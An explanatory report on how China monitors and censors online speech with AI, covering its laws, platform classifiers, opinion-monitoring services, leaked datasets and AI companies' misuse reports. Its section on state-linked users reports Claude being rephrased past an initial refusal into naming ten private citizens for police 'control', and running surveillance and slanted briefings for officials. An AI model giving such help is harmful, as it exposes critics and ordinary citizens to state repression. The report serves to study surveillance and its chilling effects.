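# AI monitoring of online speech in China and its effect on what people are willing to say

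## How speech on the Chinese internet is controlled, and the terms needed to study it

More than a billion people use the internet in China, most of them on a few large domestic platforms. Weibo is a public microblog, WeChat combines private messaging with public accounts, and Douyin is the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Software on these platforms scans what users write, sets how many others will see it, hides or removes some of it, and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. State bodies also run or buy systems that track public discussion and alert officials when a topic starts to spread. A national filter, the Great Firewall, blocks foreign platforms such as X and YouTube, which users in China can reach only with special software.

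Some researchers study how this control works, while others study whether it makes people hold back and how far the opinions people express in posts or surveys can be trusted. Both groups first need to understand the institutions involved.

### Who does what

In November 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that in internet governance Party committees lead, the government oversees and platforms carry the primary responsibility (translated in Jia and Liu, 2026, *Xi Jinping on China's internet governance*).

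The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which writes detailed rules and runs clean-up campaigns. It is as much a Party body as a government one. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, also heads the office of the Party's top cyberspace commission and is a deputy director of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to the byline of an article that Cowhig (2026) posted in machine translation in *2026*. Green, Sprott and colleagues (2024), in *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China*, list four bodies that share the work: the Propaganda Department, the CAC, the Ministry of Public Security (the police) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Their study, which a defence contractor's subsidiary wrote for a US congressional commission, reports that local offices have overlapping duties and unfunded mandates, and that the gaps sometimes let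 unrest grow.

Companies do most of the daily screening because the Cybersecurity Law makes them responsible for removing banned content. Legislators passed the law in 2016 and amended it in October 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The content banned by Article 13 includes incitement to subvert state power, separatism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information that disrupts economic or social order, and anything that endangers the nation's "security, reputation, or interests". Under Article 49, an operator that discovers banned content must immediately stop its transmission, delete or otherwise dispose of it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. If regulators find the content first, Article 52 requires them to order the operator to take the same steps. Fines under Article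 69 start at 50,000 yuan. In the most serious cases, they reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), the company may also lose its licence, and the managers responsible must each pay up to 1 million yuan.

These articles penalise a company for leaving banned content up but not for taking lawful content down, so a company in doubt has a reason to delete. Since no staff could read everything, it also has a reason to use software for the first check. Green and colleagues similarly conclude from Party publications that platforms screen their users to avoid penalties, using their own systems or hired moderators.

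The police deal with the people who post. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months and give technical help to police and state security investigations. The penalties for speech itself come mostly from other statutes. Police can detain someone for up to 15 days without a trial for a minor offence, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for more serious ones. The offence can be as small as mocking a village official over "gold" earrings, for which cyber police punished two users (Zheng, 2026, *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*).

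### The rules, from real names to the network ID

Real-name registration came first, and most later rules depend on it. Under Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, anyone who wants an internet connection, a phone number or an account for posting or messaging must give their real identity, and the operator must refuse service to anyone who doesn't. Users can still post under a nickname. Companies have interpreted the requirement differently, according to the China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media. Some ask for a name and phone number, others for an identity card number, and Huawei's cloud service for a face scan as well. The difference matters less than it seems, because a phone number can already be traced to a registered person.

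Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts each user sees, took effect in March 2022. The CAC issued them with three other departments. The industry ministry was added to the regulators in charge only in the final version (Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Translation*, 2022). Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the official term for upbeat content in line with the Party's message. They must not use algorithms to influence online public opinion or escape supervision, according to Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022). Companies must therefore steer opinion towards official values but not for their own ends. Services able to sway opinion or mobilise people must also file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

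Weeks later, in April 2022, Weibo began adding location tags to users' posts and comments, showing the province for people in China and the country for those abroad. The platform infers the location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and users cannot switch the tags off. Other platforms did the same, and CAC rules made the tags compulsory from August 2022. The stated purpose was to stop rumours and expose people who posed as locals during a crisis. Because the tags were introduced on known dates, researchers could later compare what people wrote before and after.

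The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended the system to AI-generated text and images offered to the public. Obligations developed for public posts now also cover people's exchanges with chatbots. Output must reflect "core socialist values", and the provider is responsible for it much as a publisher is. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn the user, restrict or end the service, keep records and report it. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, traces the measures' filing requirement to the 2022 algorithm rules.

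The national network ID, which has had a legal basis since 15 July 2025, changes who holds the identity behind an account. A user registers in a Ministry of Public Security app with an identity card and a face scan, and receives a "network number" or "network certificate". The number consists of letters and digits and contains no readable personal details (Wang, 2025, *New measure to ensure online safety*). When the user logs in with this credential, the ministry's service confirms that it belongs to a real person. The platform need not collect a name or card number, so the company learns less than before, but each verification passes through a police system.

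The ID is voluntary, and platforms must give equal service to people who verify themselves in other ways. At the launch, about 6 million people had applied for one, according to government figures cited by the China Media Project. A year later the total was 40 million, with more than 530 apps and sites connected, including WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, according to a police text reprinted in 管 (2026), *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全*. The same text reports 280 million verifications, or about seven per holder. But 40 million is only about 4% of a billion users, and most accounts still rely on the older registration, usually by phone number.

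The rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the internet ID scheme would further restrict expression and access to information. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote that its real purpose was to control how people behave online; that post has since disappeared. Others fear that the state could use the ID to cut a person off from the whole internet. A Peking University law professor predicted more self-censorship but granted that the ID might protect personal data. All of these are forecasts made before many people used the system, and blocking someone's ID would have little effect while other ways to log in remain open.

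The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with a new article that supports the use of AI in cybersecurity management. Rules for people and firms that publish across several platforms followed on 1 September. Zheng reported that they ban 11 practices, including spreading fake or speculative information and "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information". The last of these can cover true statements.

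A draft law on cyberbullying bears most directly on automated monitoring. The CAC released it on 29 July, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). In *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan*, Du (2026) wrote for the state-run *Global Times* that the law would require platforms to build detection and early-warning systems using databases of typical abuse, AI, big data and human review.

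The newest rules, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026), create a further digital identity on a state-planned blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This identity is also voluntary, and the police will verify individuals through channels such as the network ID. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) points out that the rules encourage links with tax, transport, digital currency and platform logins, and that independent oversight is lacking. The group worries that officials could then connect a person's money, movements and online activity far more easily.

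### The government's reasons

Officials defend these rules as protection. The CAC said the practices it banned in 2026 stir up public anger, social antagonism and regional discrimination. State media promoted the network ID as a remedy for leaked personal data and spam. Supporters of the cyberbullying draft cite Liu Xuezhou, a 17-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after mass abuse online. The draft also addresses foreign interference by covering organisations abroad that target people in China. The Cybersecurity Law bans websites and chat groups set up for fraud.

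The harms are real, and the China Media Project notes that in 2020 hackers took the details of more than 500 million people through Weibo. It also points to the 2022 breach of a Shanghai police database, which weakens the claim that data is safer with the police. Besides public safety, official motives include keeping the Party in power. In the speech that Jia and Liu translated, Xi said that a Party unable to meet the challenge of the internet could not hope to govern over the long term. According to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a translation of the official summary, he also said that AI and big data bring new challenges for governing the internet but help with it too.

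This mixture complicates any study of public attitudes. Survey respondents who say the state should monitor the internet may be thinking of scammers and bullies and have no view on political posts.

### Monitoring, censorship and punishment

Monitoring means reading, or having software read, what people write. Public-opinion monitoring, *yuqing* in Chinese, is the systematic tracking of online discussion so that officials or firms can warn about it, respond to it or steer it. Censorship means blocking, deleting or hiding content. Punishment targets the person and ranges from a suspended account to prison.

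The three often occur separately. A county office may receive a daily digest of complaints about its hospital and leave every complaint online. A filter may block a message because of one word without anybody learning who wrote it. The police may summon someone over a post that stays visible. Platforms usually use what Chinese firms call human–machine review, in which software screens everything and staff decide the doubtful cases. These systems can flag harmless content or a harmless person (a false positive) or miss a target (a false negative). Some scholars also describe an authoritarian data problem, meaning that repression removes the examples of dissent that censorship software must learn from.

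Official totals do not make these distinctions. In the article that Cowhig posted, Zhuang reports that more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items, roughly 450,000 a day, and led to action against 170 million accounts. The item total covers "illegal and undesirable information" of every kind, does not show how much was political, and excludes what platforms deleted outside the campaigns. The account total does not separate a week's mute from a permanent ban.

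### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, divides censorship into three kinds by how it affects people. Fear uses the threat of punishment to deter people from speaking or reading. Friction makes information harder to reach. For example, a page loads slowly, a search returns nothing, or a post appears so far down that few people scroll to it. Flooding buries information under other material, such as a wave of cheerful posts on the day of a scandal.

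Roberts argues that friction and flooding have an advantage over fear because they can work on people who don't notice them, while fear works only if people know of the threat. A visible ban draws attention to what it hides and can anger the people it blocks. Few people care enough about politics to spend an hour looking for a missing article, so a small obstacle stops most people, though not the determined. In her account, the state therefore aims fear mainly at journalists, activists and others with an audience, and uses friction and flooding on the general public. William Hobbs and Roberts found evidence for part of this account in 2018. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users learned to cross the firewall to keep using it, and then reached other blocked sites.

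Party guidance also favours the quieter methods. According to Green and colleagues, it treats deletion as a last resort and prefers "positive propaganda", although local officials often delete anyway to keep order and protect their careers. The rules above differ in the same way. Real names, location tags and the network ID make a speaker easier to find and so can increase fear, while the algorithm rules shape what people come across. If people talk less about a subject after a change to the algorithm rules, the drop may have nothing to do with fear.

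### What people hold back, and what they say instead

A chilling effect is a reduction in lawful or tolerated speech caused by the belief that one may be watched or punished. Green and colleagues found that censors often tolerate complaints about local corruption and mismanagement but closely protect senior leaders and one-party rule from criticism. A user who withholds a complaint about a county official that the censors would have allowed therefore shows a chilling effect, while someone who withholds a call to overthrow the government is obeying an actual ban.

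Self-censorship is broader than a chilling effect. It means withholding or softening a view one holds, for any reason, and people everywhere do it to spare a friend's feelings or keep a job. Fear of the state is only one of several causes, so a survey in which many people say they hold back does not by itself show a chilling effect.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification", most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), for stating a view one does not hold because of the expected consequences. A careful researcher may notice when people stay silent, but preference falsification puts false answers in the record, which can be harder to detect.

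Kuran showed how far the public record can drift from private opinion. Ten people might all dislike a policy, with each willing to object once enough others have. The first will object alone. The second and third each need two objectors before them, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth needs ten and so will never object. At first, one person objects and the other nine praise the policy. If the second person grows slightly bolder and needs only one objector, they join the first, which is enough for the third, then the fourth, and soon nine of the ten are objecting. Nobody's opinion of the policy has changed, but an observer counting public statements would have reported 90% support one day and 10% the next.

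Governments can fool themselves in the same way. In his speech, Xi asks officials to use the internet to understand people's views, but if monitoring frightens people, it spoils the information officials hope to collect.

### One missing post

Lin, an invented user, is a teacher in a county town with 200 followers on Weibo. In spring, Lin complained twice about the smell from a chemical plant. In June, inspectors found that the plant had poisoned the river. A researcher who gathered posts about the river found none from Lin.

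Perhaps Lin wrote three angry sentences, remembered a colleague whom the police had called in, and deleted them. Perhaps Lin did post, and a filter removed the text two minutes later or left it visible only to Lin. The news may never have reached Lin's feed. Lin may have stopped writing about public matters years ago and now complain only in a family chat, out of habit and without thinking of danger, though an old fear may have formed the habit. Lin may not care about the river, or may think the county handled the matter well and have nothing to add.

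These all look the same in the researcher's data, but only the first is plainly a chilling effect. Treating the surviving posts as the town's opinion would be survivorship bias, the error of studying only what remains after some posts have been deleted and others never written. The same problem affects Du's report that the cyberbullying draft "has drawn support from netizens" on Weibo. That may well be true, but we cannot tell from the visible comments how many people disliked the draft and kept quiet, or objected and lost their posts.

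Suppose a surveyor now calls and asks Lin to rate the county government out of ten. Lin says eight. That may be Lin's honest view, or it may be preference falsification or social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good to others, whether or not the person fears the state. Lin might also say "don't know" or skip the question, which survey researchers call item nonresponse. A list experiment is one way around the problem. The surveyor reads out several statements, including a sensitive one, and asks only how many Lin agrees with. Other respondents, chosen at random, hear the same list without the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people who agree with that statement, without any single answer revealing whether the respondent does.

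Researchers need to find out whether monitoring changes what people say and whether it changes what people tell researchers. To answer the first question, they must separate the effect of fear from the effects of deletion, habit and other factors. They can do this by assigning reminders of surveillance at random or through a natural experiment, which uses a sudden change, such as the arrival of location tags, in place of random assignment. The answers to the two questions may differ, since Lin could avoid mentioning the river on Weibo but speak frankly about it to a stranger on the phone, or do the reverse.

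## What product documents, procurement records and leaks show about automated monitoring

A filter may have deleted Lin's post about the river, hidden it, or done nothing to it. Chinese platforms disclose little about how they filter posts, so researchers infer the process from product brochures, job advertisements, tenders, and files that were leaked or left on open servers. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have also published what some users in China asked their models to do.

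*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the screening. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published the study with money from the Human Rights Foundation. The study covers Tencent, which owns WeChat; Baidu, the search company; and ByteDance, which owns Douyin. Much of the evidence is the companies' own marketing, which is good evidence that they sell a function but weak evidence that it works as described or that clients use it.

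### One post, step by step

Suppose Lin posts a sentence on Weibo blaming the county for the state of the river, with a photo of dead fish that has a slogan written across it. The steps below combine what Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance describe. Weibo may order them differently or leave some out, and the scores are invented.

Software usually starts by comparing Lin's sentence with lists of banned words and phrases. It also extracts the slogan from the photo with optical character recognition, and it would transcribe a video's soundtrack, so that the same lists cover every format. If it finds a match, it can block the post, delete it or send it to a reviewer.

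Officials help shape the rules that companies enforce. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that China Digital Times, a site that archives censored material, published 718 leaked censorship directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020. The directives made detailed demands about content and about reporting back. They are strong evidence of what officials ordered, but they don't show how LeTV implemented the orders in software.

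Screening also reaches private messages. In September 2025, a live broadcast picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", which stayed on the sender's desktop but vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, took the story from a post on X and adds that another user tried the phrase with the same result. These two reports are not enough to establish whether a word list or a more complex system blocked the joke. Tencent also sells a feature for workplace platforms that can check nicknames, personal signatures, group chats and internal announcements.

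If Lin's post passes the lists, it goes to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to belong to a category. Baidu's Content Censoring Platform applies classifiers to text, images, audio, video and live streams. Its main categories are pornography, prohibited content, advertising abuse and "nausea/discomfort". None is called politics, so political posts presumably count as prohibited content.

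The classifier gives each post a probability, and the platform uses thresholds to decide what to do with it. A platform might block anything that scores 0.9 or more, send anything from 0.5 to 0.9 to a reviewer, and publish the rest. Lin's post scores 0.7, so it goes to a reviewer. If the platform lowers the blocking threshold to 0.65 in the week of a political anniversary, the same post is blocked without anyone reading it, even though the law hasn't changed. A researcher who counted posts that week would find fewer complaints and might wrongly conclude that people had become more afraid. Companies have a reason to set thresholds low because the Cybersecurity Law penalises them for leaving banned posts up but not for blocking permitted ones.

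Tencent's Intelligent Content Security Audit system tracks how users behave as well as what they post. It gives users risk scores, penalises repeated or severe violations more heavily, and keeps logs so that staff can trace what happened. Baidu's platform also adds up violations. If the software flagged Lin's two complaints in spring, Lin enters June with a worse record than a neighbour who has never posted, and might lose the account for a post that might only be deleted if the neighbour wrote it. Ryan and colleagues write that users generally don't know how platforms reach these decisions and have no formal way to appeal.

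Some cases go beyond action against an account and involve the police. Baidu reports that it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases. These show that cases can pass from a platform's detection system to the police, but they concerned fraud and cybercrime and are not evidence that Baidu reports political posts.

The platform can now do one of four things with Lin's post:

- **Publish it**, and let the recommendation software treat it like any other.
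- **Hold it**, keeping it out of feeds and search results until somebody has checked it.
- **Downrank it**, so that it sits low in search results, deep in a comment thread, or in front of a small audience.
- **Delete it**, with or without a penalty for the account.

ByteDance describes similar screening on Douyin, where machines and reviewers check videos before the recommendation software spreads them widely. In a 2023 bulletin, the CAC, China's internet regulator, also described how WeChat's short-video feature used improved AI models to block "vulgar or unhealthy" material before it circulated.

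Downranking is the friction that Roberts described, and it makes self-censorship harder to study. If Lin's post gets three views, Lin may decide that nobody in town cares about the river and stop writing about it. The platform would have caused that silence, but Lin would feel discouraged, not afraid, and would honestly tell a surveyor that nobody had ever censored anything.

### The people who check the doubtful cases

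Lin's post scored 0.7, so it goes into a review queue. Baidu's Human–Machine Review Platform separates high-risk items from standard ones and leaves satire, coded speech and other context-dependent content to human reviewers. Baidu says the platform logs each decision with a tag for the relevant policy, and that staff re-check a sample.

Ryan and colleagues examined a sample of 100 job advertisements for this work, posted in 2025. Most employers asked for little beyond a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and the ability to follow detailed guidelines. They most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is below the average wage in major cities. Some also wanted "political acumen" or the ability to spot topics about to become popular online. Managers had to know about databases and system design, and usually earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. Many platforms hire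 reviewers through other firms. The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, counted more than 3,000 human resource companies in this business in 2025.

These job advertisements are more trustworthy evidence of the need for human reviewers than the brochures are, since a company gains little by advertising for staff it doesn't need. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now performs much of the work of online censorship. That is plausible given the volume of posts, but neither the advertisements nor the product pages show what share of posts a person sees.

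Baidu says its platform feeds reviewers' decisions back into training, and employers ask even junior reviewers to help "optimise" the system by reporting its mistakes, new slang and coded political references. Suppose a reviewer thinks Lin's post is probably harmless but deletes it to be safe. The deletion becomes a training example, and the next version of the classifier might give a similar post 0.8 instead of 0.7. If many reviewers do the same, the software will start to remove posts that no rule forbids. Feedback therefore makes the software better at copying reviewers, even when they don't apply the rules correctly.

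Large companies sell these tools to smaller ones. Tencent offers its Tianyu platform, which it also uses for WeChat, to other internet and media companies that must comply with the content rules. Baidu offers its system as a cloud service or as software that runs on the client's own servers, which suits government bodies that must keep data in-house. A small forum can therefore screen posts much as a large company does without building its own system. If many forums buy the same classifier, they will probably make the same mistakes.

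### The business of warning officials

Screening determines whether Lin's post can stay up, while public-opinion monitoring, or *yuqing*, tracks whether anger about the river is growing and reports this to paying clients. The industry grew out of a 2007 scandal, according to the China Media Project. Parents searching for their missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. Outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it.

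By 2008, state media, private companies and universities were setting up centres to monitor online stories for officials who wanted to prevent unrest and companies that wanted to protect their brands. In 2013, the newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported that local governments made up 57% of the clients. The online arm of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, was about to pass 100 million yuan (roughly $16 million) in revenue from this work.

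Eefung, a company founded in Changsha in 2010, sells a typical set of products under the names Eagle Eye and Eagle Strike. One follows news outlets and large portals, another watches social networks around the clock and sends early warnings, and a third helps analysts write reports. Eefung claims in its advertising that the report tool makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. The company also founded a data-processing research centre with a software park and the National University of Defense Technology, a military university.

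An invented example shows how such a service could work. In a normal week, 20 posts mention Lin's river. On the day of the inspection, 300 do by noon, which triggers an alert on the dashboard. An analyst reads the most popular posts and sends a half-page note to the county propaganda office by two o'clock. The office could publish the test results, send water trucks, ask platforms to delete posts, or wait. Lin's post may appear in the note and stay online, and Lin would notice nothing unless an official later acted on the note.

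Counting words is imprecise because a search for the river's name also returns posts about fishing trips and wedding photos. A language model can pick out the posts about the poisoning, summarise the complaints and draft the note. The industry had been trying to automate and cut costs long before such models existed. In 2016, as analysts fell behind online discussion, an academic newspaper under China's State Council urged the industry to adopt big data.

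### The dataset on an open server

In March 2025, the China Media Project described files that appear to come from the public-opinion monitoring business. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server in China. The files contain articles published roughly between February and December 2024, ranging from official announcements to sensational pieces by individual bloggers. Each article comes with the same instruction for a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", analyse the whole article and choose a category. The stated aim is to filter information for public-opinion monitoring services.

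The prompt describes 38 categories, including everyday ones such as culture and sports. It gives the highest priority to military information, social developments and current affairs developments. The social category covers social problems, conflicts over people's livelihoods and emergencies, so an article about Lin's river would probably go there. Under current affairs, the prompt names Taiwan's political situation, the only explicit example of its kind that the China Media Project found in the list.

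The model returns its answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. When the researchers gave the prompt and an article to Ernie Bot, Baidu's public chatbot, it returned one of the categories in that format. An ordinary chatbot can therefore do this sorting without special training, so a small firm or a county office can set it up cheaply.

The labels record what an article is about, regardless of whether it is accurate or loyal. The military material includes both a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers and a warning that North Korea had made its region a powder keg. Some categories overlap, and reports of officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social and current affairs.

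The prompt does not instruct the model to delete anything. The article about North Korea and one about Taiwan have since disappeared from the internet, but the writer, the platform or a regulator could have removed them for reasons unrelated to the labels. The files are good evidence that somebody was using language models to sort Chinese articles for a monitoring service and ranked politics and social unrest above sport. They do not show who received the results or what anyone did with them.

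The dataset's owner is also unknown. The server had a link to Baidu, and the China Media Project sometimes refers to "Baidu's dataset" in its article, but says it could not confirm that Baidu was the source. Baidu sells cloud services, so the files might belong to a customer. It is unclear whether a company chose the 38 categories or a regulator imposed them. The researchers examined only a small part of the data, so the rest could lead to different conclusions.

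### Monitoring in Uyghur and Tibetan

Most monitoring software works best in Chinese. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, according to official statistics, and not all of them read or speak their group's language. Ryan and colleagues argue that this market is too small for a company to recover the cost of building an advanced language model for Uyghur or Tibetan, so the state is paying for the work.

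In 2023, the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its website lists monitoring online opinion and analysing sentiment among its research priorities. The researchers want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyse text, pictures, emoticons and video, follow topics as they spread, and issue warnings. They also intend to cover countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad, some of which have Uyghur or Tibetan communities. The website is good evidence of the laboratory's intent, because a government-funded laboratory has little reason to invent a goal like this, but it doesn't show that a finished platform exists.

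In September 2025, the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, invited bids to move a Tibetan language model onto servers with Huawei chips. The notice indicates that the branch had such a model or expected to have one, but it does not establish that a supplier completed the job or that anyone uses the model for monitoring. A telecoms company could also want a Tibetan model for customer service or translation. A project that the Lhasa authorities announced in June 2025 is more suggestive of monitoring, because they linked Tibetan language models to the city's "long-term stability", a common official phrase for preventing unrest.

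People still do some of this work. Ryan and colleagues reproduce an advertisement for a content reviewer who can read Tibetan and Uyghur. The need for such staff may have grown in 2026, when a new law took effect that requires content undermining ethnic unity to be deleted and reported. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that the state's tools are weaker than outsiders assume. In Lopez's tests, AI models still wrote hate speech when asked to in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. The tests are a useful check on the grander claims, but they measure what a chatbot will write, while a monitoring system has to recognise what someone else has written. A government laboratory may also have models that the public cannot try.

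### The Geedge leak and the network underneath

Equipment inside the telecoms network can monitor all the traffic that passes through it, including attempts to get around the Great Firewall, while a platform can screen only what people do on the platform. In September 2025, a large leak from Geedge Networks, which builds such equipment, gave outsiders a rare look at it. The company's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, a leading designer of the firewall.

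The leaked files contain more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from Geedge and MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. They record services for governments in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, and exports to countries such as Myanmar and Pakistan. InterSecLab, a research group, spent nine months indexing and translating more than 100,000 documents for a 76-page analysis. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, has summarised that analysis.

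Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits at a telecoms operator and uses deep packet inspection to examine the data inside internet traffic as well as the addresses. Encryption hides the words of a message, but the size and timing of the data can still reveal what kind of program sent it. Geedge therefore uses machine learning to classify traffic, for example to spot VPNs, which people use to reach blocked sites. The gateway can also monitor mobile subscribers in real time. A companion product, Cyber Narrator, lets security agencies search for VPN users and set new blocking or monitoring rules based on the results, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*.

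People and machines divide the work here much as they do on platforms. In Law's summary of InterSecLab's findings, software flags users or traffic patterns as suspicious, and analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do next. The Globe and Mail also examined the files and found an account of a July 2024 meeting in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where technologists and researchers discussed how to stop people bypassing the firewall.

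Work logs and code are better evidence than a brochure, because Geedge did not write them to impress buyers. Engineers have also used the leaked code to build and run a copy of the gateway, so it is a working product. The leak is less informative about how widely China uses it. The Jamestown Foundation groups Xinjiang and Fujian under "pilots and deployments", and a pilot might cover a few thousand people or a whole province. The gateway inspects connections, so it is poor evidence of how anyone treats a post on Weibo. It does give people who use foreign sites to speak freely a reason for caution, because the network may reveal that they use a VPN even if nobody can read what they write.

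### What state-linked users asked ChatGPT and Claude to do

AI companies can see what their users type, and since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have reported several attempts by users in China to build monitoring tools. The early cases mostly involve sales and planning. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write marketing material for a social media listening tool. Its makers claimed it had sent reports of protests to the Chinese security services. They also used OpenAI's models to debug code, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

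OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two more proposals. One user wanted project plans and promotional text for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and flag journeys by "high-risk" people it classed as Uyghur-related. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not verify that any Chinese government body had used either tool.

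OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", a police term for people on watchlists. The system would also download their videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data and none on collecting it. The same group asked for assessments of the risks from protests, petitions, school bullying and crowds in Shanghai. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who they worked for.

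Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that a unit it believes to be a city's cyber police used its Claude models to run a monitoring system. The unit worked with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. It collected material from websites, searched a government surveillance database and sent supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The accounts it tracked included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which shares protest footage and censored news from China with a large audience on X.

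In a related case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. The user, whom Anthropic links to a police academy, rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The categories of control included stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for a coercive talk, and closely watching their movements and messages. Anthropic does not report whether the police took any of these measures against the ten. If they did, the people around them would have had good reason to say less, an effect that counts of deleted posts would not capture.

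Another operation produced *yuqing* briefings, a type of document the industry has sold for years. Each day, Claude processed from 15 to more than 30 articles and posts from sources that included Weibo, X and YouTube, scored them for political sensitivity and wrote them up for officials. Its instructions also required it to write "Taiwan authorities" instead of "Taiwan government" and to put quotation marks around phrases such as "human rights violations". Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor ran the system for government clients. Officials who rely on such briefings learn of criticism only after someone has recast it as hostile, so they may misjudge public opinion even when citizens speak frankly.

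AI may also have reduced the staff that surveillance requires. Anthropic reports that an operation in China that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, argued in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Law considers it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced what China spends on keeping order. Both could be right, because offices could use the savings on staff to run more investigations.

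These reports are better evidence of real use than tenders or brochures, because the companies saw the requests and the answers. But outsiders have to trust the companies' judgement about who was typing, and the companies are more confident in some cases than in others. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. The shift from sales pitches in 2025 to working systems in 2026 may reflect better models, but it may equally reflect which accounts each company happened to catch.

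The companies also cannot see what users do after they are banned. Axios reports that some of those Anthropic blocked moved to open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports on "cyber special operations" against critics. The reports mention 300 operators in one province and experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open models, while other updates refer to using AI for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI could not confirm the experiments, but it found public traces of other operations described in the reports, including a fake obituary for a living dissident. A police office that runs such a model on its own machines leaves no record with any AI company, so further evidence of its use would probably have to come from another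 leak.

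## What researchers find when they test platforms from outside

Brochures and leaked files rarely show which posts disappear, so researchers test the platforms from outside. Some download posts soon after publication and check later which are gone. Others send test messages and see which ones arrive.

### What disappeared in 2011

The best-known study is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which were still there. They studied mainly blogs and local forums and left out microblogs such as Weibo. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed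 about 13% of posts on average.

A post's topic alone explained little about whether censors removed it. They removed 24% of posts on the subjects that the researchers had rated most sensitive in advance, and 16% on the least sensitive. The event behind a post mattered far more. The researchers found 87 bursts, short periods when posts on a topic rose sharply, and identified the event that caused each one. They then compared the share of posts removed during each burst with the share removed at other times. For events with what the researchers called collective action potential, the share removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. These events included protests and crowds, news about people who had organised them before, and nationalist anger of a kind that had led to protests. For government policies, the share was on average 1 point lower during the burst, and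 for other news it was 4 points lower.

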